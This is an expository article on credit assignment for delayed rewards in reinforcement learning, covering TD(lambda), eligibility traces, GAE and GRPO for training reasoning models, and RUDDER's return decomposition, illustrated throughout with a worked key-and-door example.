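# Learned credit assignment for delayed rewards, and whether credit can be placed on chosen concepts

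## Why delayed reward makes learning hard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. Its only feedback is a number, the reward, which is high when things go well and low when they go badly. In many tasks the reward comes long after the decision that led to it. For example, a chess player can lose on move 40 because of a careless pawn move on move 12. The program then has to work out which earlier decisions to make more likely and which less likely. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. A decision's credit is the share of the outcome that a learning rule attributes to it.

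Several families of methods address the problem. TD(lambda) and n-step returns give most credit to the steps closest to the reward. Return decomposition trains a network to predict the total reward of a run and splits that prediction among the steps. Hindsight credit assignment compares how likely an action was beforehand with how likely it is given the outcome. Temporal value transport sends credit to whichever moment the program has just retrieved from memory. These methods all determine which time steps receive credit. Researchers, mainly those working on brain-like AGI (a hypothetical general AI whose learning algorithms resemble those of the human brain), also ask where inside the program the credit goes and whether a designer could direct it to a chosen concept.

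### Basic terms

The agent is the program that acts, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each time step t, the agent observes a state sₜ, takes an action aₜ, receives a reward rₜ and moves to the next state. An episode is one run from start to finish. The agent's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. Learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

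That total is the return. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the sum of discounted rewards from a given step to the end of the episode:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward nine steps away counts for 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent, of its full value. With γ = 1 there is no discounting.

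The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from it on average if it follows its policy:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

The value of an action, q(s, a), is the same average for an agent that takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The agent does not know these true averages, so it learns an estimate, V(s), usually with a neural network. Below, "value function" means this learned estimate unless we write "true value function".

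The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average in the same state:

A(s, a) = q(s, a) − v(s)

The last quantity is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, which compares two successive value estimates:

δₜ = rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

A positive TD error means that a step turned out better than estimated. The agent can compute the error one step later, without waiting for the episode to end, which is why so many learning rules use it.

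### The key-and-door example

A standard test in this field, which Pignatelli and colleagues call the key-to-door task, has an agent pick up a key long before it reaches the door that the key opens. A stripped-down version with ten steps is small enough to solve by hand:

- At step 1 the agent takes a key or leaves it, each with probability 1/2.
- At each of steps 2 to 9 an apple worth 1 appears with probability 1/2, whatever the agent does.
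- At step 10 a door pays 10 with probability 0.9 if the agent took the key, and with probability 0.1 if it did not.

Rewards are not discounted unless stated otherwise. The eight apple steps give an average of 1/2 each, or 4 in total. The door adds an average of 0.9 × 10 = 9 with the key and 0.1 × 10 = 1 without it. Taking the key therefore has a true value of 13, and leaving it has a true value of 5. Since the agent does each half the time, the expected return for the episode is 9. The advantage of taking the key is 13 − 9 = +4, and the advantage of leaving it is 5 − 9 = −4.

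| Point in the episode | True value with the key | True value without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before step 1 | 9 (no choice made yet) | 9 (no choice made yet) |
| After step 1 | 13 | 5 |
| After step 5 | 11 | 3 |
| After step 9, at the door | 9 | 1 |

A good method should assign a credit of +4 to taking the key and zero to the walk. The apples give reward, but the agent gets them whatever it does, so its actions on the walk don't affect that reward.

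An agent whose value estimates already matched the table would assign credit correctly at once. Its TD error on taking the key would be 0 + 13 − 9 = +4. On the walk, the error would be +0.5 whenever an apple appeared and −0.5 whenever none did. At the door, with the key in hand, it would be +1 nine times in ten and −9 one time in ten. The errors would average to zero both on the walk and at the door. But the agent starts without the table and has to estimate its values from returns that vary a great deal.

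The return has a variance of 27, or a standard deviation of about 5.2. The eight apple steps contribute 1/4 each, for a total of 2. The door gives a reward of 10 in half of all episodes, which contributes 100 × 1/4 = 25. The choice at step 1 accounts for 16 of the 27, because it moves the expected return 4 above or 4 below the average. The remaining 11 is luck, with 9 from the door and 2 from the apples.

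Luck on this scale makes single episodes misleading. Suppose the agent leaves the key, finds six apples, and the door gives its reward anyway. The return is 16, well above the average of 9, so a rule that reinforced every action in an above-average episode would make leaving the key more likely. Averaging over enough episodes fixes this. After 20 episodes, ten with the key and ten without, the gap between the two average returns is 8 with a standard error of about 1.5, which is enough to see the key's effect. If the walk grows from 8 apple steps to 800, the gap is still 8, but the standard error after 20 episodes rises to about 6.5 because the agent collects more unrelated reward between the key and the door. It would then need about 380 episodes to get back to the earlier precision.

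The advantage of +4 also depends on the agent's policy. If the agent takes the key with probability p, the advantage of taking it is 8 × (1 − p), which shrinks to zero as the agent learns to take the key every time. The key still matters just as much, but taking it is no longer better than what the agent does on average.

### Minsky's question

Marvin Minsky posed the credit assignment problem in 1961. A game such as chess or checkers ends in a win or a loss, but each success depends on "a vast number of internal decisions", and he asked how a learning system could divide the credit among them. The simplest method is to give each of a million decisions a millionth of the credit. Minsky argued that this works only where the decisions are nearly independent, and that machines built this way are therefore weak at solving problems. He agreed with Allen Newell that a bare "win" or "lose" carries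 too little information to learn from in any reasonable time, and that a system should break the game into subgoals and reinforce the moves that reach them.

Equal shares misplace most of the credit in the key-and-door example. Taking the key raises the expected return by 8. Dividing each return evenly over ten steps assigns only 0.8 of that difference to step 1 and the other 7.2 to the walk and the door, where no decision had any effect.

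Pignatelli and colleagues collect half a dozen of the many later restatements of Minsky's question. They find agreement on the informal idea that credit measures the influence of an action on an outcome, but much less agreement on the mathematics. They tabulate nine candidate measures, including action values and advantages. A measure of true causal influence would remain valid if the environment changed, but it is very hard to learn from experience. Action values are easier to learn, but they record only a statistical association between actions and returns.

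The survey also distinguishes credit from optimal behaviour, using an example in which the first action alone decides the outcome. Every later action is optimal because no alternative does better, but none was necessary for success. Similarly, an agent can behave perfectly during the walk in the key-and-door example and deserve no credit for it.

### Which moment, and which part of the agent

Minsky's phrase "internal decisions" covers two problems that later work treats separately. Temporal credit assignment is deciding which earlier time steps should get credit or blame for an outcome. Structural credit assignment is deciding which of the agent's internal features or parameters should change because of that outcome.

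Suppose the agent has solved the temporal problem and correctly places +4 on step 1. At that step, a key is in view, the key is yellow, the room has a blue floor, and the agent has just turned left. If the agent's network has a pattern of activity for each of these facts, any of the patterns could take on the extra value. The timing of the reward does not show which one should, because they were all active at the same moment. An agent that attached the value to "yellow" would do just as well on this task as one that attached it to "key". The two agents would perform differently only when they met a yellow object that opened nothing, or a grey key.

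*Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) pairs the temporal problem with TD learning and the structural problem with backpropagation, both textbook algorithms. Backpropagation calculates how a small change in each network parameter would alter the output error, and training then adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. The paper notes that structural methods alone struggle to capture causes and effects many steps apart, so practical systems combine them with temporal methods. In a typical deep reinforcement learning agent, the TD error sets the size and direction of the correction, and backpropagation spreads that correction over the parameters.

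Neuroscientists distinguish structural from temporal credit assignment slightly differently. *Thalamocortical contribution to solving credit assignment in neural systems* (2021) calls the problem structural when an animal faces several cues at once and has to credit those that contributed to the reward. It calls the problem temporal when the animal has to find which past cues and actions led to a distant reward. It also adds a contextual problem, which is to credit a combination of cue and action only in the setting where it works. This use of "structural" doesn't quite match the other one, because it refers to cues in the world rather than parameters inside a network. The two are still related, since an animal can only learn about a cue that its brain represents in some way.

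Minsky described an early failure of structural credit assignment. R. M. Friedberg had built a system that generated random programs of 64 instructions and ran each on a very simple task, such as computing the logical AND of two bits. When a program succeeded, the system reinforced its individual instructions in their fixed positions. It learned some of these tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than chance alone would have. Minsky argued that the system failed because it credited instructions individually. A working program succeeds because of groups of instructions that do a job together, such as subroutines, and Friedberg's system could not credit a group.

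Most of the literature on delayed reward addresses only the temporal problem. Pignatelli and colleagues explicitly exclude structural credit assignment from their survey, and a method that does well by their standards may still assign value to the color yellow rather than to the key.

### Three things that make the temporal problem hard

Pignatelli and colleagues trace the difficulty to three properties of a task, which they call depth, density and breadth.

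Depth is the number of steps between an influential action and its outcome, and great depth produces delayed effects. Sometimes the action leads to reward only if the agent later does other things correctly, such as carrying the key to the door and using it. In other tasks the later decisions make no difference and the reward is simply late, which psychologists call delayed reinforcement. The ten-step example is of this second kind, since the agent has nothing left to decide after step 1. The agent must then ignore everything between the action and the reward, but most methods use closeness in time as a stand-in for cause, so they reinforce the actions just before the reward whether or not those actions did anything. Discounting makes learning harder still because it shrinks the advantage of the early action. With γ = 0.9, the advantage of taking the key falls from 4 to about 1.5. The survey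 finds no agreed way to diagnose how much of an agent's failure comes from delay.

Low density means that actions seldom have much influence on the outcome. Researchers often confuse this with delay, but an action can have a large, reliable effect that arrives late or a weak one that arrives immediately. Influence is low when the environment is very random, or when only a few states or one exact sequence of actions earns any reward. If the door stays at step 10 but gives its reward with probability 0.55 with the key and 0.45 without it, the delay is unchanged, but the gap between the two choices drops from 8 to 1. The agent would then need about 3,100 episodes to distinguish the gap from noise as clearly as it did after 20 in the original task.

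The survey measures density by how much knowing an action changes the probabilities of the possible returns. It averages this change over the steps of the task, using the policy that makes the average largest. In the original key-and-door example, knowing whether the agent took the key gives about 0.53 bits of information about the return. Knowing its action at any other step gives none, so the average over ten steps is only 0.05 bits.

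Breadth is the number of different histories that lead to the same outcome. The survey's abstract calls these transpositions, a chess term for reaching the same position through different orders of moves, and its later discussion refers to the dilution of credit. Suppose that step 1 offered nine keys, any of which worked, and that the agent either took one key or left empty-handed, with all ten options equally likely. The average return would rise to 12.2, and the advantage of taking any particular key would fall from 4 to 0.8, although each key would work as well as before.

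When many routes lead to the same return, an agent that only needs to collect reward is less likely to go wrong, but credit assignment is harder. Common algorithms tend to stop exploring once they have found a few routes that work, so their estimates for the other routes stay poor. An advantage compares an action with its alternatives, so it is only as accurate as the estimates of those alternatives. The ten-step example tests breadth less severely than delay. A return of 14 can arise in 140 ways (70 arrangements of four apples, with or without the key), but the agent chooses only whether to take the key, and the arrangement of apples is luck.

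Researchers also have trouble telling a failure of credit assignment from a failure of exploration, because an agent that has never opened the door has nothing to assign credit for. According to Pignatelli and colleagues, exploration has to produce the first successes, and credit assignment has to turn them into a policy that no longer succeeds only by chance. They consider it an open question how few successes a method needs, and think that number is useful for comparing methods. The key-and-door example removes the exploration problem because the agent takes the key in half of its episodes from the beginning. If it still fails to learn that the key matters, the problem is its credit assignment.

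## TD(lambda) and n-step returns: credit by closeness in time

An agent that knew the true values in the key-and-door example could credit its choice at once, but it has to learn those values first. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, is the standard way to do so. After each step, the agent moves its old estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the next state:

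V(sₜ) ← V(sₜ) + α·δₜ

The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves. Researchers call this rule TD(0), or one-step TD. It bootstraps, meaning that it corrects one estimate using another. Its drawback is that a reward's effect moves back only one step per episode.

Suppose the agent keeps an estimate for taking the key and a separate estimate for each later step with and without it. All estimates start at zero, the step size is 1, and the agent updates each estimate as it reaches that step. In the first episode with the key, the reward of 10 at the door changes only the estimate for standing at the door with the key. In the second such episode, step 9 leads to a state with a high estimate, so the estimate for step 9 rises too. The estimate for taking the key first rises in the tenth such episode. If the agent instead stored the episode and ran the updates from the last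 step to the first, that estimate would rise after one episode.

A step size of 1 is also unrealistic in a noisy task, because each new sample replaces the old estimate. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate for taking the key reaches half of the door's average reward only after about 97 episodes in which the agent takes the key.

### Longer returns and eligibility traces

One remedy is to wait for several rewards before bootstrapping. The n-step return adds up n rewards and then uses the value estimate for the state that follows:

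Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·rₜ₊ₙ₋₁ + γⁿ·V(sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 5, the reward from the door moves back five steps per episode and reaches the choice in the second episode where the agent takes the key. n must be at least 10 for the reward to reach the choice in the first. The designer therefore has to know roughly how long the delay is, and an n that suits one delay may be too short for another.

The λ-return avoids a single cut-off by averaging n-step returns of every length:

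Gₜ^λ = (1 − λ)·(Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λ·Gₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²·Gₜ⁽³⁾ + …)

The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1, and the full return gets the weight that remains when the episode ends. At λ = 0 only the one-step return counts, which gives TD(0). At λ = 1 only the full return counts, which gives Monte Carlo learning, with no bootstrapping.

TD(λ) reaches almost the same result without waiting for later rewards. The agent keeps an eligibility trace z(s) for every state, a number that records how recently it visited that state. At each step it makes three changes:

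- z(s) ← γλ·z(s), for every state s
- z(sₜ) ← z(sₜ) + 1, for the current state only
- V(s) ← V(s) + α·δₜ·z(s), for every state s

A single TD error thus changes the estimates for all recently visited states, and the most recent ones change most.

In the key-and-door example, the trace for the choice is 1 at step 1 and is multiplied by γλ at each later step, so it is (γλ)⁹ when the agent reaches the door. That is 0.387 if γλ = 0.9 and 0.002 if γλ = 0.5. If all estimates are zero and the door gives a reward of 10, the reward adds 3.9 to the choice's TD error sum in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Step 9, where the agent's actions had no effect, gets 9 or 5. The choice receives 5.9 per cent of the ten steps' total weight from the reward when γλ = 0.9 and 0.1 per cent when γλ = 0.5, compared with 10 per cent under the equal division that Minsky criticised.

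### Why the two calculations agree

In the forward view of TD(λ), each update uses an average of n-step returns, so it depends on rewards that are still to come. The backward view keeps traces, which let each new error change the estimates for earlier states.

The two views agree because an n-step return is a sum of TD errors in disguise. Subtract V(sₜ) from it, and the result is δₜ + γ·δₜ₊₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹·δₜ₊ₙ₋₁. Every value estimate in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The TD error i steps ahead belongs to every n-step return with n greater than i, and the weights of those returns in the average add up to λⁱ. The average is therefore

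Gₜ^λ − V(sₜ) = δₜ + γλ·δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²·δₜ₊₂ + …

These weights match those of a fading trace. In a table with a row for each visited state and a column for each TD error, the forward view adds up the entries row by row, and the backward view adds them up column by column as the errors arrive. *Forethought and Hindsight in Credit Assignment* (2020) derives this reordering for λ = 1 in four lines of algebra.

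The argument assumes that the value estimates stay fixed until the episode ends. An agent that learns after every step changes its estimates while it is still adding up errors, so the forward and backward views no longer match exactly. *True Online Temporal-Difference Learning* (van Seijen, Mahmood and colleagues, 2015) showed that ordinary TD(λ) approximates the forward view only when the step size is small. The paper's simplest example has one state, which the agent visits T times before it receives a reward of 1. With λ = 1, the trace grows to T. If the step size is 0.2 and T is 10, ordinary TD(λ) raises the estimate from 0 to 2, which is twice the true value. The forward view raises it to 0.89.

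An older fix resets the trace to 1 at each visit instead of adding 1. van Seijen and colleagues gave an example in which this removes all the benefit of a longer return, because a feature that is active at every step has its trace reset at every step. Their own algorithm, true online TD(λ), matches an online version of the forward view exactly at any step size. It applies to linear value functions, where each state has a list of features φ and the estimate is a weighted sum of them. The corrected trace is

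eₜ = γλ·eₜ₋₁ + φₜ − αγλ·(eₜ₋₁·φₜ)·φₜ

The last term reduces the increase for features whose trace is already high. In the one-state example, it limits the trace to about 4.5 instead of 10, which gives the correct 0.89. A second correction, to the weight update, accounts for estimates that change during the episode. The extra computation at most roughly doubles the running time.

None of this affects the key-and-door example, because the agent never returns to a state within an episode. Van Seijen and colleagues proved that all these versions then make identical updates if each state has its own estimate. A neural network doesn't meet that condition because it shares parameters between states. The efficient backward form also depends on linearity, and *Effective Multi-step Temporal-Difference Learning for Non-Linear Function Approximation* (2016) works from the forward view instead.

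### Bias, variance and discounting

The same weighted sum of TD errors can also train the policy, as an estimate of the advantage of the action at step t. This method is called generalized advantage estimation, or GAE. In PPO, a widely used policy-learning algorithm, a second network called the critic estimates values, and GAE uses those estimates to assign credit to actions.

The choice of λ trades bias against variance. Bias is the error that would remain if the agent averaged over endless episodes with its current value estimates. Variance measures how much the estimate of the advantage changes from one episode to the next. For the key-and-door example with γ = 1 and all estimates at zero, the figures are:

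| λ | Weight of the door's payment at the choice | Average gap between taking and leaving the key | Variance due to luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.016 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.387 | 3.1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 11 |

The true gap is 8, so every λ below 1 gives a biased estimate at this point. With λ = 1, the choice gets the right credit on average even in the first episodes, but the estimate has the return's full variance of 27, including all the variance due to luck.

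Lowering λ doesn't help at the start. The gap is about 2.4 times the standard deviation of the luck at λ = 1 and about 2.1 times at λ = 0.9, so the lower setting removes slightly more signal than noise. Once the value estimates match the true values, the average gap is 8 at every λ, and lowering λ only removes noise. The best λ therefore depends on how accurate the agent's value estimates are.

Discounting shrinks the weight of late rewards by the same arithmetic, but permanently. If γ = 1 and λ = 0.9, bootstrapping brings the missing part of the door's reward back to the choice over later episodes, but if γ = 0.9, that part never arrives because the agent's objective gives late rewards less weight. With both at 0.9, the weight of the door's reward at the choice falls to 0.15 in the first episode. The discount factor matters more when delays are longer. Over a walk of 800 apple steps, a discount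 factor of 0.99 leaves only 0.03 per cent of the door's reward at the choice, whereas 0.999 leaves 45 per cent.

### The case for crediting recent events

These methods all assume that an event deserves more credit the closer it is in time to the reward. Richard Sutton, who developed TD learning, stated this as a heuristic in 1984. It is a reasonable guess when nothing is known about the environment, since causes often come shortly before their effects.

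Daley, Machado and White (2024), in *Demystifying the Recency Heuristic in Temporal-Difference Learning*, studied what happens to TD learning without this heuristic. They considered every update of the form h₀·δₜ + h₁·γ·δₜ₊₁ + h₂·γ²·δₜ₊₂ + …, where hᵢ is the weight a state's update gives to the TD error i steps later. In their weak version of the heuristic, these weights never rise and never become negative. The n-step return satisfies it, with n equal weights followed by zeros, and so does the λ-return. They proved that, when h₀ is 1, the weak version holds exactly when the update target is an average of n-step returns with no negative weights. With such targets, the value estimates converge to the true values under standard conditions. If hᵢ rises at any point, some n-step return gets a negative weight, which weakens the guarantee that each update reduces the error and can make learning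 diverge.

Their counterexample has two states and no rewards, so both true values are zero. At each step, the agent stays in its state with probability 0.4 and switches with probability 0.6. It updates each state's estimate using only the TD error from one step later. Suppose the estimate is +1 for the first state and −1 for the second. One step after visiting the first state, the agent is most likely in the second, where the estimate is too low and the TD error is positive on average. The rule therefore raises the first state's estimate, which was already too high. With γ = 0.9, the gap between the two estimates grows by about 21 per cent with each full expected update.

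Daley and colleagues also tested whether credit has to fade smoothly, using a random walk over 19 states with a reward at each end. They compared return estimates that had the same theoretical convergence rate, so only the shape of the fading differed. Weights that fell in stages did better than smoothly falling ones at large step sizes. Weights that stopped after 10 or 20 steps did worse than weights with a long tail. This suggests that the λ-return works well partly because its long tail immediately gives distant states a little credit.

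These results explain why recency makes value learning stable, but they don't show that recent actions caused the reward. Although TD(λ) converges to the true values in the key-and-door example, it assigns most of the credit to the wrong steps until it gets close.

Recency is a poor guide when the true delay is long or fixed. A. Harry Klopf suggested in 1972 that a neuron's readiness to learn might rise to a peak some time after it fires, then fall. Such a curve would suit a known delay, as when animals learn to avoid a food that made them ill hours after they ate it. But a rising curve violates even the weak recency heuristic, and Daley and colleagues conclude that using one would probably require a learning signal other than the TD error.

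According to Pignatelli and colleagues, crediting actions by recency fails worst early in training. A good policy walks straight from the key to the door, so its actions are both recent and useful, but an exploring agent may take hundreds of pointless steps along the way. One way to shorten the sequence is the options framework, which lets an agent choose extended actions such as "go to the door", each with its own low-level policy. If the entire walk counted as one decision, the key-and-door example would have three decisions, and the first would keep a weight of 0.81 at λ = 0.9. The agent would still need to learn that the walk is useful as a single action.

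### Traces that depend on more than time

The agent can use a different λ in each state, so that a trace fades faster in some states than in others. For instance, λ can be 1 on the walk, so that the choice keeps its full weight, and lower where the agent's estimates are already reliable. The agent can also use an interest function, which sets how much each state matters for learning. *Selective Credit Assignment* (2022) treats many such rules as one family, in which weights set how much each update contributes.

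These weights interact with bootstrapping. If a designer sets the interest to zero on the walk, to stop irrelevant steps from collecting credit, and leaves λ at 0.9, the estimates for the walk stay at zero and can't carry the door's value back to the choice. The estimated gap between taking and leaving the key then settles at 3.4 instead of 8. Setting λ to 1 on the walk fixes this but brings all the luck back into the estimate. Emphatic TD, which Pignatelli and colleagues describe, offers another fix by giving extra weight to states whose estimates other updates rely on.

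A more basic difficulty is that the designer has to know in advance which states matter. Pignatelli and colleagues warn that handmade interest functions can introduce human bias. They report that Klissarov and colleagues instead learned the function, adjusting it to improve the agent's later learning, and got better results on Atari games and simulated robots.

In *Adaptive Pairwise Weights for Temporal Credit Assignment*, Zheng, Vuorio and colleagues (2021) learned a weight for each pair of moments, based on the state in which the agent acted, the state in which the reward arrived, and the time between them. In the key-and-door example, ideal weights would give the choice full credit for the door's reward and none for the apples. The variance of the estimate would fall from 11 to 9. With 800 apple steps it would fall from 209 to 9, removing nearly all the extra variance from the longer walk.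 But the agent has to learn these weights from the same noisy episodes. Zheng and colleagues found that it often can during ordinary training, and that it then performs better than competing methods, but these experimental results don't guarantee that the agent will learn good weights.

An ordinary eligibility trace credits only the states the agent passed through. *Expected Eligibility Traces* (2020) replaces it with an estimate of the average trace over all the histories that lead to the current state. In the variant with nine working keys, suppose the state at the door records only that the agent has a key. If the agent took the red key and got a reward at the door, an ordinary trace credits only the red key. The expected trace credits all nine keys, including the eight the agent didn't take. Each gets a ninth of the weight because each leads to that state equally often.

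*Selective Credit Assignment* describes a parameter η that mixes the two kinds of trace, from fully expected at η = 0 to ordinary at η = 1. *Predecessor Features* (2022) relates expected traces to the successor representation, which predicts the states the agent will visit next. The expected trace instead estimates which states came before. Both traces still fade at the rate γλ. They also measure what usually comes before a state, so a step of the walk that always precedes the door gets credit even though it made no difference.

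### One reward for a whole answer

Training a language model to reason is now a prominent case of delayed reward. The model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. A checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise.

Early attempts used PPO with settings from other tasks. A λ of 0.95 is common for games and simulated robots, but *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) points out that the final reward then reaches a token k positions earlier with a weight of only 0.95ᵏ. That is 0.6 per cent after 100 tokens and almost zero after 1,000. Bootstrapping could supply the rest if the critic were accurate, but *VAPO* (2025) notes that engineers commonly start the critic from a reward model, which has a different training objective, so the critic's first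 estimates are biased. Both papers recommend λ = 1 for training the critic. VC-PPO, an earlier method, combined this with λ = 0.95 for the policy, and *VAPO* follows it in using separate values for the two. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) set both γ and λ to 1 and found that plain PPO was enough to improve reasoning as training was scaled up. This fits the key-and-door figures, where λ = 1 works better while the value estimates are poor.

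Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, removes the critic altogether. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm scores each answer against the group. In the notation of *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026), answer i with reward Rᵢ receives the advantage

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer receives that same number.

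*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) derives GRPO from REINFORCE, an algorithm that reinforces each action in proportion to the return. GRPO resembles GAE at λ = 1, except that GAE would subtract the value estimate at each token from the final reward, while GRPO subtracts the prompt's estimate for every token.

Ideal credit would be much more specific. *OPPO* (2026) defines it as how much each token changes the probability of success, and these changes add up to the final reward minus the value at the start. Credit in the key-and-door example adds up in the same way. In an episode where the agent has the key, collects four apples and gets a reward at the door, the return is 14, which is 5 above average. The exact TD errors are +4 for the choice, a total of zero for the walk and +1 for the door. Before dividing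 by σ, GRPO would assign 5 to each of the ten steps.

Mishra and colleagues call this a "fundamental credit assignment failure", because a correct answer reinforces its filler as strongly as its decisive step. This is true of a single answer, but the errors cancel over many answers. Suppose the agent turns left or right at random during the walk, with no effect on the reward. Left turns occur as often in good episodes as in bad ones, so the pushes towards "left" average to zero. Taking the key occurs more often in good episodes, so it keeps a positive push. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that with large groups, GRPO's average update points in the same direction as an update that credits each token correctly. *TPPO* (2026) derives a similar result for GAE at λ = 1. Uniform credit differs from Minsky's equal shares because each action receives the entire outcome, and comparison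 across episodes separates the useful actions from the rest.

The drawback is that the updates are noisy. If the key-and-door agent's policy has one adjustable parameter (a log-odds) for each decision, the average push towards taking the key is 2 per episode. The push on an irrelevant turn averages zero but has a standard deviation of 2.6, which averaging over twenty episodes reduces to about 0.6. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) notes that in language models, too, each token's update includes the contributions of all the other tokens as noise. The problem worsens with length. If a model has an even chance of success, the final reward has a variance of 0.25, and in an answer of 10,000 tokens the average token accounts for a ten-thousandth of that variance.

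GRPO also learns nothing from a prompt when all the answers in the group score the same, because every advantage is then zero. Mishra and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and measured how many independent directions the updates from a group covered. The effective number was about two, whether the group had two, four or eight answers. They attribute this partly to uniform credit, but they did not compare it with token-level credit, and the model still learned faster with larger groups.

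They also argue that GRPO becomes biased in tasks with rewards along the way, because it counts rewards received before the action being evaluated. At the door, for example, it would include the apples. This makes the advantage estimate wrong, but it adds noise to the update at the door without biasing it. Earlier rewards can't depend on the present action, and the paper's own derivation shows that subtracting a quantity that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged.

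Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, tried to bring traces back without a critic. They trained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics and reported an average gain over GRPO of more than 3 points on five benchmarks, and 4.5 points for the 7-billion model. Better credit assignment may not explain the gain. Their method uses the same whole-answer advantage in place of every TD error, so their formula gives tokens near the end of an answer less weight than earlier ones. A variant whose weights rise from the start of the answer also beat GRPO, so the results don't show which tokens deserve the credit.

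There are theoretical reasons to expect a final reward to be enough in some tasks. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from final outcomes requires more data than learning from feedback on every step by at most a factor that grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of steps, provided that the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough. That factor can still be very large for an answer of 20,000 tokens.

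*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines when a model that learns only to judge final outcomes will also learn to track whether individual steps are correct. It identifies three conditions. The outcome must not be obvious before the model reasons about it, training must reduce the model's errors, and the outcome must depend largely on whether the steps are correct. If solutions often reach the right answer through faulty steps, the final reward provides little information about the steps.

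Practice is changing as model outputs get longer. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and considers uniform credit crude but workable for shorter answers, which range from about 500 tokens for school mathematics to more than 30,000 for competition problems. Models that act as agents, by browsing the web or editing software, commonly produce 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over 10 to 100 or more turns. One software-engineering setup that Zhang cites averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such an agent makes one wrong tool call at turn 3 and the task fails, uniform credit gives dozens of correct later actions the same penalty. Estimating the value at intermediate points would help. One method samples several new continuations from each point, but Parthasarathi and colleagues note that this takes far more computation. Other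 researchers train a model to divide the final reward among the tokens, which is a form of return decomposition.

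## Return decomposition: credit as a change in predicted return

Return decomposition trains a network to predict an episode's return from the events in it, then gives the agent part of the predicted return at each step in place of the late reward. This is called reward redistribution. TD methods instead keep the reward at the step where it occurs and carry its effect back to earlier steps through value estimates.

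Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, developed the best-known version. The name stands for "return decomposition for delayed rewards". The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent plays complete episodes, and the algorithm stores them with their returns.
2. A network reads each stored episode one step at a time. After every step, it predicts the return of the whole episode.
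3. The algorithm subtracts each prediction from the next one. The difference becomes the new reward for the step in between.
4. At the end of the episode, the algorithm adds a correction, equal to the actual return minus the last prediction.
5. The agent learns from the new rewards with an ordinary algorithm such as PPO, and the cycle repeats with its improved policy.

If ĝₜ is the prediction after step t, the new reward for that step is

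r̂ₜ = ĝₜ − ĝₜ₋₁

When we add up these rewards, every prediction between the first and the last cancels. The rewards and the correction sum to the return minus the starting prediction. RUDDER adds the starting prediction to the first reward, so the total for each episode equals its return exactly.

### The key-and-door example with payment withheld

Suppose the environment now withholds all reward until the end of step 10, when the agent receives a single sum between 0 and 18. The agent still sees each apple appear and whether the door opens.

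A perfect predictor starts at 9, the average return. Taking the key raises the prediction to 13 and leaving it lowers the prediction to 5, so the choice gets a credit of +4 or −4. On the walk, the prediction already includes half an apple for each step, so an apple adds 0.5 and a step without one subtracts 0.5. With the key, the prediction includes 9 for the door, so the last step gets +1 if the door gives 10 and −9 if it gives nothing. Without the key, the prediction includes 1 for the door, so the last step gets +9 or −1. These final amounts are the correction in step 4 of the algorithm, because nothing earlier in the episode shows whether the door will give a reward.

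| Episode | Starting prediction | Choice | Walk | Door | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, four apples, door pays | 9 | +4 | 0 | +1 | 14 |
| Key, four apples, door pays nothing | 9 | +4 | 0 | −9 | 4 |
| No key, six apples, door pays | 9 | −4 | +2 | +9 | 16 |
| No key, two apples, door pays nothing | 9 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 2 |

In the third episode, the return is well above average even though the agent left the key. That choice still gets a credit of −4, and the step at the door, where the luck occurred, gets the credit for it.

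These numbers are the same as the TD errors of an agent with perfect value estimates. To arrive at them, a TD learner has to pass information about the door back through the walk, whereas RUDDER's network learns from finished episodes and can use its memory to link the choice directly to the return.

### Why the best policy stays the same

Two tasks are return-equivalent if they differ only in their rewards and every policy has the same expected return in both. They therefore have the same optimal policies. RUDDER meets a stricter condition because it keeps the total reward of each episode unchanged.

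A poor predictor may slow learning, but it does not change which policy is best. Suppose its prediction wrongly jumps by 3 at step 4 and stays 3 too high until the end. The agent gets an extra reward of 3 at step 4, and the correction subtracts 3 at the end, so the error cancels out of the total return.

Return equivalence alone doesn't make learning easier. Leaving the whole reward at the end is return-equivalent too. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore define an optimal redistribution as one in which the expected sum of later rewards is zero after every state and action. For a task that pays only at the end, they prove that a redistribution has this property exactly when the expected new reward for each step is the difference between two successive action values in the original task:

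q(sₜ, aₜ) − q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

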